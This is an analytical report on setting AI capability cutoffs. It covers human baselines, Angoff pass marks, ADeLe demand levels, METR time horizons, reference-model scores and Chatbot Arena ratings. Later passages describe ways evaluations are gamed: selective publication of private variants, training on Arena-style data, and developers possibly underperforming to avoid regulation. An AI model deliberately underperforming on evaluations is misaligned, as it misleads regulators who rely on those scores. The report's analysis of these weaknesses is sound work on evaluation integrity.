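Samples of experts are often far smaller than 100. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares language models with high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers, using 12 people from each group. A random sample of 12 people has a 28% chance of including nobody from the top 10% of their group.

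Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design AI experiments. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline. The better of two randomly chosen experts stands, on average, at the 67th percentile of experts, and the best of three at the 75th. The leading model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, exceeded this baseline. That is good evidence that it beats a typical expert of the kind they recruited, but weak evidence about the very best. (Their recruits had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a typical one was already well above the average researcher.)

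Measuring human success rates on very hard questions requires impractically large samples. Burden and colleagues would like to label the levels of their difficulty scale by the share of people who succeed, up to levels that only one person in 100,000 can manage. They estimate that directly confirming a one-in-100,000 level would take about 100,000 people. Even then, there would be a 37% chance that none of them succeeded, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300,000 people.

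They suggest several ways around this, one of which is to test people on questions of medium difficulty, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to harder questions. In an invented example, half of people succeed at level 1 and 10% at level 2, so the odds of success fall from 1:1 to 1:9. If each further level also divides the odds by nine, about one person in 6,600 succeeds at level 5.

Small errors in the middle of the curve become large ones at the end. If 10 people out of 100 succeeded at level 2, the true rate could easily be 6% or 15%. At 15%, the same calculation gives about one person in 1,000 at level 5, and at 6% about one in 60,000. Using many questions at each level would narrow this range. It would not test the assumption that the odds keep falling at the same rate, since nobody has data from the top of the scale. (Romero and colleagues extrapolate in another direction, from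 the people tested to the whole world's population.)

Testers could also recruit people who are likely to succeed. This can show that a question is solvable, but it doesn't give the success rate for the whole population. A stratified sample, which tests separate groups and weights each by its share of the population, can sometimes supply that rate. Suppose one adult in 1,000 can read chest X-rays, and only 10% of those specialists read a particular difficult X-ray correctly. If nobody else succeeds, the overall rate is one in 10,000. A tester could estimate this rate with 100 specialists and 100 other adults, provided the assumption about everyone else is correct. Zero successes among the 100 other adults would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% in that group, which would make the overall rate about 300 times the estimate. Stratifying works best when the tester already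 has good reason to believe that non-specialists cannot do the task.

### Rare skills and impossible tasks

Testers also have to decide how narrow the comparison group should be. Burden and colleagues suggest recruiting people with advanced education or technical training for complex scientific reasoning, and a broader sample for general language comprehension. They recommend screening participants and recording their education and experience, so that others can adjust the results later.

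When nobody in the sample succeeds, the tester cannot tell whether very few people can do the task, nobody can, or the task is faulty, for example because its answer key is wrong. Recruiting experts can settle some of these cases, since one correct answer proves that a person can do the task.

Testing more people does not help with abilities that no person has. Burnell and colleagues give the example of perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A generality cutoff that covered these abilities would need a different kind of score for them. Where a human comparison is inappropriate or infeasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why and to provide another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment.

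### Tools, time and pay

Studies differ on whether human participants may use AI. *AwarenessBench* allowed calculators and electronic dictionaries but banned search engines and chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let its 424 online participants use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model write the code for every expert, as it did for the models under test, but did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

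Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same tools as the AI system. This is fair, but it can keep a test from measuring the ability it was designed to measure. For example, if both people and the AI system can search the internet, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching.

Letting people consult a model that outscores them can also make a human-referenced cutoff largely model-referenced in practice. Suppose people score 60% unaided and may consult a model that scores 90%. If they all copy its answers, they all score 90%, and a new system that scores 90% only matches them. Their scores would rise again when a better model is released. The rule in *TasteVal* limits this effect but doesn't remove it, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that a different coding model could change their results.

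The rule for which tools the human comparison group may use should depend on the cutoff's purpose. A law about job losses should compare an AI system with workers who have their usual tools, including AI. A claim about general mental ability requires a comparison with people working unaided, because otherwise the result will partly reflect the quality of their software. Either way, the rule must name the permitted tools and their versions, because "a skilled adult with AI assistance" will mean something different each year.

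The comparison can also depend on how much time and money each side gets. Jaffe and Sherburn gave experts and models the same limits of 120 total hours and 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor for each task. They also paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of background reading beforehand. Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's, so with equal budgets instead of equal hours, it could have made many more attempts and might have done much better.

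At the other extreme, participants in the *Complementarity* study earned £15 an hour and spent about three minutes on each question. Scores from such short attempts may show how people perform in ordinary online work, but probably not the best they can do.

Low effort reduces people's scores and therefore raises an AI system's percentile. Taking the 80th percentile of attempts, as the world-model benchmark did, corrects for this only roughly, because it removes failures by people who tried along with careless ones. It also combines good attempts by different people on different problems, so the resulting human baseline may be higher than nearly every participant's own score.

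Even on a professional exam, people may not try their hardest. Martínez points out that bar candidates gain little from scoring above the pass mark, so a very high percentile on the bar exam means less than it would on an exam used to select the highest scorers.

### Whether people are a stable standard

Even a perfectly measured human baseline would go out of date, because human performance changes. Average scores on IQ tests rose in many countries during the 20th century, typically by about three points a decade. This is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In some countries the rise has since slowed or reversed. Publishers of IQ tests set the average at 100 by testing a sample of the population, a process called norming. When scores rise, they have to test a new sample and reset the scale.

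If average IQ scores rise by three points a decade, norms that are 20 years old are six points out of date. IQ scales have a standard deviation of 15, so someone at the 50th percentile of the old sample would be at about the 34th percentile of the new one, and someone at the 99th would be at about the 97th. The same cutoff, "the 99th percentile of adults", would therefore require better performance after each re-norming.

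The Flynn effect raises human scores slowly compared with the pace of AI progress. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of bar exam candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth. If lawmakers expect to revise a cutoff every few years, errors in choosing and testing the human sample will usually matter more than the Flynn effect.

Human performance can also change faster than the Flynn effect suggests. Katz and Bommarito chose bar candidates from before the pandemic as their comparison group, citing anecdotal evidence that learning had since suffered, so candidates from only a few years later might have set a different standard. AI could cause a larger shift. People who hand a task to AI may lose practice at doing it alone, even as their results with AI improve. The median score without AI would then fall while the median with AI rose. A fixed percentile would become easier for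 an AI system to reach if the rule used unaided scores, and harder if it used assisted ones.

A rule-maker can avoid this drift by naming a particular sample, such as adults tested in 2026 without AI, and keeping its results as the standard. For when the questions need replacing, Burden and colleagues suggest equating, which compares two groups of people through questions that both have answered. Suppose the 2026 sample answers 60% of the shared questions correctly and a 2031 sample answers 66%. If the 2031 sample still scores lower on the new questions than the 2026 sample did on the ones they replaced, the new questions are harder, and testers can adjust for the difference. The shared questions must stay secret until then, or the 2031 sample may do better on them because some people have seen the answers.

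## Pass marks on tasks of known difficulty

Whether a system reaches a pass mark does not depend on how people score on the same test. But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much success is enough. Examiners in professions such as nursing have made these decisions for decades, and their usual method relies on an idea of human competence, even though the resulting standard seems to concern only the tasks.

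### How examiners set a pass mark

Many licensing bodies use a method that the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971. It works as follows:

1. The exam board recruits judges who know the occupation and the people entering it.
2. The judges agree on a description of a candidate who is only just competent, meaning someone who deserves to pass but has nothing to spare.
3. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly.
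4. Each judge adds up the estimates, which gives the score the judge expects from the barely competent candidate.
5. The board averages the judges' totals, and the result is the pass mark.

In an invented example, three judges assess a test of five questions, each worth one mark.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
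| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | **3.00** | **2.60** | **3.25** | **2.95** |

The pass mark is 2.95 out of 5, or 59%. Judge B alone would have set it at 52% and Judge C at 65%. To narrow such gaps, many panels discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did, and then estimate again.

The second step brings in human competence, because the judges picture the barely competent candidate from their experience of teaching or working with beginners. The pass mark is still criterion-referenced, since all the candidates could pass or all could fail. It becomes less criterion-referenced if the judges lower it because they learn it would fail 70% of real candidates.

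The method also adjusts for difficulty. If the board replaces question 1 with one as hard as question 5, the expected total falls by 0.60 to 2.35, and the pass mark falls to 47%. Both pass marks equal the average score the judges expect from a barely competent person. An AI model's average may not change in the same way. A model with a 55% chance of answering each question correctly, however hard people find it, would average 2.75 on both tests, which is below the first pass mark and above the second. If each test had 100 questions in the same proportions, the model would usually fail the first and usually pass the second.

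A panel setting a cutoff for AI would also have to decide which barely competent candidate to imagine. A barely general AI system is harder to imagine than a newly qualified accountant, because nobody has spent years watching such systems succeed and fail at a job.

### Rating what each question demands

Angoff's judges combine everything that makes a question hard into one estimate, while ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) separates the causes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) describes 18 scales, each with a written rubric for rating questions. Eleven are for how much of a cognitive ability, such as logical reasoning, a question requires, and five are for how much knowledge of a particular field it requires. The last two are for how unusual the question is (atypicality) and how long a competent person would need for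 it (volume), both of which can make a question harder without requiring more skill.

The rating, called a demand level, runs from 0, meaning the question doesn't require the ability, to 5+. Each level has a description and three example questions. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

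OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each one, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Because the five were co-authors of the paper, outsiders who had only the rubrics might agree less.

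Measuring one ability of a model then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Sort the questions by their demand level for that ability. At each level, keep only questions with no higher rating on any other scale, so that a failure is less likely to have a different cause.
3. Calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results.
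4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability score.

(The published scores are areas under the curve, which come to nearly the same number if the model rarely fails the easiest questions.)

For knowledge of natural sciences, this procedure left 3,785 questions for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability score of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability score would still be 4.3. The model would therefore pass a 60% pass mark on the original questions and fail it on the enlarged set, but it would pass a pass mark of level 4 on both.

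The score also does not depend on which other models the researchers test. In the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) contrast ADeLe with methods that infer abilities from the results of many models at once. One such analysis found three underlying abilities and another found only one.

The 50% convention is harder to defend for a legal cutoff. A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the questions at that level, and few employers would call that competent. Testers can read the same curve at 80% instead, but this can change how models compare. Suppose two models succeed half the time at level 4. The first model's odds of success quadruple with each level down, so it reaches 80% at level 3. The second model's odds only double, so it reaches 80% at level 2. A law that used such a scale would have to specify both the success rate and the level.

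Scores above 5 need particular caution. The rubrics stop at 5+, so a score of 5.33 comes from extending the curve past the hardest rating. The curve's shape there depends partly on an assumption that success would reach zero at level 20, and this assumption carries half the total weight in the fit.

### Classifying general-purpose models

Burden and colleagues used ADeLe in their proposal for deciding which models are general-purpose. They started with a list of 14 abilities and chose four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They consider these a minimum and accept that another selection might be defensible.

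They tried three ways to average a model's scores across the domains. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, the geometric mean gives low scores more influence, and the harmonic mean gives them even more. A model that scored 5, 5, 5 and 1 would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. The real models' scores were much more even, so the choice of mean made little difference.

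| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Highest cutoff met (3.0, 3.5, 4.0 or 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |

The position of the cutoff mattered much more, except between 3.0 and 3.5, where none of the 15 models scored.

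Burden and colleagues favour a cutoff of 4.0, which would exclude GPT-4o, their example of a general-purpose model, under all three averages. A cutoff of 3.75 would include it, along with the four models that scored higher. The discrepancy is small, but it weakens the case for 4.0, which rests largely on that example.

Starting from clear cases is a respectable way to set a pass mark. In the contrasting-groups method, examiners choose some people they already consider competent and some they do not, test both groups, and set the pass mark where it best separates them. Burden and colleagues do something similar with models. The weakness is that the cutoff depends on which models seem impressive at the time. GPT-4o might have been an obvious example of a general-purpose model in 2025, but someone choosing examples a few years later could easily pick stronger models and set a higher cutoff.

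The table also shows that the 14-billion-parameter model qualifies at 4.0 and GPT-4o does not, even though Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered slightly more questions correctly overall (71.3% against 69.8%). The 14-billion-parameter model is distilled, meaning that its developers trained it on the output of a much larger model.

The choice of domains probably explains this. Zhou and colleagues found that scores for knowledge depend mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length before answering do better at logic and mathematics. The distilled model is small and reasons at length. The four domains include logic and mathematics but none of the five knowledge scales. If an authority added knowledge as a fifth domain, GPT-4o might overtake the smaller model.

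### Translating levels into shares of the world's people

A demand level of 4 means little to most legislators, so several researchers have tried to express the levels as the share of people who would succeed. Zhou and colleagues matched their five levels of knowledge roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They estimated that about one person in 10 to the power (level − 1) could answer a typical question, and used this as a rule of thumb for the other scales. Level 4 would then mean one person in 1,000. Burden and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Zhou study, use 10 to the power of the level itself, which makes it one in 10,000.

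Romero and colleagues try to replace the rule of thumb with measurements. Their basic formula is

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), or equivalently *p* = 1/*B*<sup>*L*</sup>

where *L* is the level, *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly, and *B* is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2.

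Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's people, so Romero and colleagues estimate *p* with language models. They collected human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a public set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR. They give a language model a question, the success rate of the people who tried it and a description of those people, and the model estimates the success rate for everyone in the world. One PISA question, for example, asks for a man's walking speed, given the length of his pace and a formula, and 19% of the 15-year-olds tested answered it correctly. The model has to allow for people who never had the schooling or have forgotten it, and for the effects of age and illness.

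The world's population includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "human level" easier for AI to reach than a comparison with healthy, educated adults would.

To check the method, the researchers gave language models the results of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the results of the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. The five models' estimates were off by an average of 0.03 to 0.04 (three to four percentage points) on ICAR and 0.12 to 0.16 on TIMSS.

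These errors can be compared with those of a much simpler method, which assumes that the whole sample did exactly as well as the subgroup. On ICAR, the simple method had an average error of 0.068, and the language models roughly halved it. On TIMSS, its average error was 0.129, and only two of the five models did better, by less than a percentage point. The simple method also ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the true rates, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models.

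The TIMSS errors also followed a geographical pattern. In a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, the estimates correlated with the real results at about 0.59. In another group, which included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02. This pattern is a serious fault in a scale meant to represent the whole world, because most people live outside the countries where the estimates worked. Romero and colleagues, however, consider it a useful sign that the method responds to cultural distance.

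Even a good result on these checks would be weak evidence that the scale is accurate at the top. The high levels are supposed to represent rare successes, such as answering a question that only one person in 10,000 can answer. An error of three percentage points is 300 times that success rate, though it is small for a question that half of people can answer.

### What "level 4" means for different abilities

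After estimating world success rates, Romero and colleagues checked whether success becomes ten times rarer with each level. For each ability, they averaged the difficulty of the questions at each demand level and fitted a straight line to the averages. The slope of the line gives the base, which is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. The base was about 5.1 for knowledge and 32 for volume.

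With these bases, level 4 in the basic formula means one person in 5.1<sup>4</sup> (about 680) for knowledge and one in 32<sup>4</sup> (about a million) for volume. These figures leave out the straight line's intercept. Including it, and using the slightly different difficulty formula that the paper adopts for this calibration, gives about one in 1,400 for knowledge and one in 90,000 for volume.

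| Ability | Fitted base | Level 4 from the base alone | Level 4 from the full line | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 41,000 | 0.86 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 680 | 1 in 1,400 | 0.77 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 60 | 0.98 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 27 | 0.57 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 21 | 0.43 |

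R² measures how closely the averages follow the line, with 1 being a perfect fit. Each line has at most five points, so even a high value is weak evidence.

For some abilities, the fit fails. The line for understanding other minds slopes the wrong way, which would mean more people succeed at the questions rated harder. Romero and colleagues suspect they had too few questions at levels 3 and 4. For atypicality, R² is only 0.12, so the rated level barely predicts how many people succeed. The fit for comprehension is also poor, and its base is so close to 1 that people did almost as well on questions rated hard as on those rated easy.

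These results are a problem for the proposal by Burden and colleagues, because attention, conceptualisation, quantitative reasoning and comprehension are close to their four domains. If the fitted lines are even roughly right, a cutoff of 4.0 sets very different standards across domains, even though the number is the same. It requires a level of attention that one person in 41,000 reaches and a level of comprehension that one person in 21 reaches. Averaging the four scores then lets a high score in a domain where high scores are common offset a low score in one where they are much rarer.

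An authority could set a pass mark without the human labels. For example, it could require level 4 comprehension as the rubric describes it, without claiming how many people can reach that level. Separate pass marks for each ability would then be safer, since an average assumes that a level is worth the same on every scale.

### Human working time as the unit

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, measures task length in hours of human working time, a more familiar unit than demand levels. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

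To calculate a model's time horizon, METR's researchers collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a few seconds of work to many hours. They paid skilled people to attempt them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model itself may take much less time.

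The procedure resembles ADeLe and shares its 50% convention, but it puts every task on one scale and bases difficulty on observations of people instead of a rubric. A rule-maker could use it to set a pass mark, for example by regulating any model with a time horizon above eight hours.

In the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The study also found that the horizon was doubling every seven months, authority Romero and colleagues cite. In February 2026, after revising its set of tasks, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and METR had few harder ones to test it on. Even six hours is about seven times the earlier figure. But an eight-hour cutoff would fall inside the interval, so this measurement could not have shown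 whether the model was above it.

Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. In the 2025 study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were roughly a fifth as long as those they completed 50% of the time. A model with a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks might therefore reach 80% only on tasks of about one hour.

The human times also depend on who does the work. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's maintainers to fix the same problems. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours may take an experienced colleague one, so anyone setting a cutoff in hours has to specify whose hours they mean. Most of METR's timings came from people who were skilled but new to the task.

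Zhou and colleagues raise a deeper problem, though they do not direct it at METR by name. Their volume scale is also based on the logarithm of human working time, but they think volume should be separated from ability. Their example is an exercise of ten simple additions, marked correct only if every answer is right. It is harder to pass than a single addition but needs no more skill at arithmetic.

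The same effect can lengthen a time horizon. Suppose a long task consists of equally easy steps, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. It would complete 69 steps in a row about half the time. Halving its error rate would raise that to about 138 steps, doubling its time horizon even though it had not learned to do anything new. This is a fault if the cutoff is meant to measure skill, but it matters less if the cutoff is about replacing workers, because an employer cares whether the whole job gets done.

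The main problem with using the time horizon as a generality cutoff is its narrow range of tasks. A program that was excellent at software and poor at everything else could have a very long horizon. The measure could be one part of a generality cutoff, alongside similar scales for law, medicine or teaching, but building those scales would require timing professionals in each field.

### Whether people and machines find the same things hard

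Angoff's method, the ADeLe rubrics and METR's timings all define difficulty in terms of people. If AI models find different things difficult, a pass mark might not show what the people who set it intended. This concern is reasonable, since Zhou and colleagues themselves observe that language models may solve very hard college mathematics and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic.

Romero and colleagues reply that human and machine errors are correlated if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. They cite experiments with simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where success fell along a standard S-shaped curve as difficulty rose. They also cite METR's finding that models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. Both results concern averages over many tasks, so a model could still fail a particular question that almost any person could answer.

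Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a given model would answer an individual question correctly, using only the question's 18 demand levels and the chance of guessing the answer. To score the program, they in effect paired a question the model had answered correctly with one it had not, and checked whether the program gave the first a better chance. It did so in 84% of pairs on average, where random predictions would give 50%. The figure was 81% on kinds of task that the program had not seen in training, and 75% on entirely new benchmarks.

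So the demand levels carry information about what is hard for models. But the program learned from each model's own results how much each demand mattered. Its success shows that these demands affect models, but it doesn't show that they affect models and people to the same degree. On new benchmarks, its accuracy fell further for reasoning models (by 5 to 11 points) than for the others (by 1 to 6). Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mainly to gaps in the range of questions, including a shortage of very hard ones. The rubrics may also describe reasoning models less well.

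Knowledge is a likely area where difficulty really does differ between people and models. A person who can answer advanced chemistry questions has usually spent years studying chemistry and can't answer equally advanced questions about law, while a language model learns from text about both. A question that one person in 10,000 can answer, because few people study the subject, may therefore be fairly easy for a model. Romero and colleagues find that current AI ranks higher relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities.

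The objection applies most strongly to the human labels. "One person in 10,000 could do this" describes people, and a model that succeeds at the task may lack the other abilities such a person would have. The objection is weaker against the demand levels, because researchers can test whether the levels predict a model's success and rewrite any rubric whose levels don't. It applies more to an Angoff pass mark, because judges set that mark by estimating how a human candidate would perform.

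To exclude uneven models, a rule could require both near-perfect success on easy questions and 50% success at a high level. A model that solved half of the level 4 problems but failed one in ten at level 1 would then not count as competent. ADeLe's present questions are not well suited to the first requirement because few of them are very easy. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models about as capable as GPT-4 scored below 75%, which excluded most such questions.

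## Comparison with other models

To set a pass mark, someone must rate the difficulty of tasks or time people doing them. Comparing an AI model with other models requires neither. A rule can make the comparison in three ways:

- Name one reference model and use its measured performance as the cutoff ("at least as capable as GPT-4o").
- Use a model's rank or rating within a pool of models ("in the top ten").
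- Measure the distance from the best models of the day ("no more than a year behind the leader"). This is a frontier-relative cutoff, which moves as the best models improve.

### One named model as the cutoff

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) worked out a reference-model cutoff for the European Commission's research service. They wanted to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", a category that the EU's AI Act reserves for the most advanced general-purpose models. Their cutoff is therefore higher than one separating narrow from general systems, but the same method would work for that purpose with a weaker reference model.

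The study tested 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), MATH-level-5 (the hardest tier of a mathematics problem set) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). It combined each model's four results into one score using principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many measurements with a few.

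The method is easiest to picture with two benchmarks. Each model is a point on a graph, with its score on one benchmark on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the points form a long, sloping cloud. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the points are most spread out, called the first principal component. A model's position along that line summarises both of its scores. The calculation is the same with four benchmarks.

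Before doing this, Hobbhahn and colleagues convert each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the 33 models. Otherwise, a benchmark with widely spread scores would dominate. The whole procedure reduces to one formula, with benchmark scores written as fractions:

Score = 3.27*G* + 2.60*P* + 2.30*M* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

Here *G* is the model's result on GPQA-diamond, *P* on MMLU-Pro, *M* on MATH-level-5 and *H* on HumanEval. Subtracting 5.25 sets the score of a model with average results to zero. The four weights differ mainly because scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others. When results are measured in standard deviations, each benchmark has between 23% and 26% of the total weight.

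The regulator would choose the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, which gives a cutoff of 0.99. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o and to an invented model.

| Benchmark | Weight | Invented model | Weighted | GPT-4o | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
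| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 | 0.902 | 1.79 |
| Sum | | | 6.43 | | 6.23 |
| **Score (sum − 5.25)** | | | **1.18** | | **0.98** |

(GPT-4o comes out at 0.98 here instead of 0.99 because the published weights are rounded.)

The invented model passes, although GPT-4o beats it on two of the four benchmarks. If it had scored 43% on GPQA-diamond instead of 50%, its total would be 0.95 and it would fail. It would also fail if the regulator had chosen OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference model, since that model scored 2.79. (The highest possible score is 4.90.)

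To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would screen out weak models before running every test:

1. Run the model on MMLU-Pro. If it scores below 65%, stop, because it does not have high-impact capabilities.
2. Run it on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The minimum scores here are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the total. In the full proposal, these would include two tests of longer programming work, so the formula would need new weights.

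The percentages are only illustrative, but the screens can contradict the formula. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval would total 2.33, far above GPT-4o's total, but the first screen would still exclude it. This conflict matters for models that reason well but know relatively little, such as the small distilled model that outscored GPT-4o on the demand-level scales.

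Although GPT-4o alone sets the cutoff, the other 32 models affect the weights. Some of their results are plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly solved 73% of the hardest mathematics problems, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but scored 8% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures, and a regulator would have to repeat it.

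They checked whether such details change the ranking. Removing any one benchmark left about 96% of pairs of models in the same order, and removing 20 of the 33 models left about 99% in the same order. These are good results for the ranking as a whole, but a cutoff depends on the few models near it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and two more percentage points on MMLU-Pro would have closed the gap.

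Developers also have a reason to score badly if a high score brings extra legal duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputational damage to discourage this, because customers read the same benchmarks. They would also let the regulator's result override the developer's if it were substantially higher.

### Ratings within a pool

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, rates models by votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that A wins is

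*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

*GenAI Arena* (2024), which uses the same system to rate image and video generators, gives the example of a model rated 1,200, which should win about 64% of the time against one rated 1,100. Ratings of 5,200 and 5,100 would give the same 64%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the ratings.

The underlying statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, makes the same point in another way. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) writes the probability as A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Strengths of 16 and 9 give 16/25, or 64%, and so do strengths of 160 and 90. (The older Elo system in chess uses the same curve but updates ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. The Bradley-Terry method fits all the games together.)

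A cutoff rating of 1,200 is meaningless until someone fixes a point on the scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, sets the rating of a 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,000. On this scale, a model rated 1,200 should win about 76% of its contests against that version of GPT-4, counting ties as half a win.

The choice of anchor matters because the pool of models changes. Suppose three models have ratings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and the organisers keep the average at 1,000. If they retire the weakest model, they must lower the other two to 950 and 1,050 to restore the average. Neither model has changed, but the one that just met a cutoff of 1,000 now fails it. Anchoring the scale to one model avoids this problem.

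Even with an anchor, a high rating does not guarantee correct answers, because one of two wrong answers can still win the vote.

### How the pool and the submissions affect a ranking

The Bradley-Terry method gives reliable ratings only if the contests are a fair sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found several ways in which Chatbot Arena's contests were not a fair sample. The site let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

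Choosing the best result raises a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because every measured rating includes some luck. Singh and colleagues report margins of error of about 20 points either way, which imply a standard deviation of about 10 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of a model, the highest-rated copy would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, but a rank or a fixed cutoff ignores margins of error. (The size of the gain from larger numbers of versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues report that in simulations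 it was about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.)

Developers can also improve their Arena results by training on the kinds of questions that visitors ask, and some developers receive far more of these questions than others. Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

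The organisers also affect ratings when they retire models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. If old and new models rarely face the same opponents, the votes provide little information for comparing them.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and so had an interest in the outcome. That is a reason to treat their broader accusations of favouritism with caution, but it doesn't explain why identical copies of a model received different ratings.

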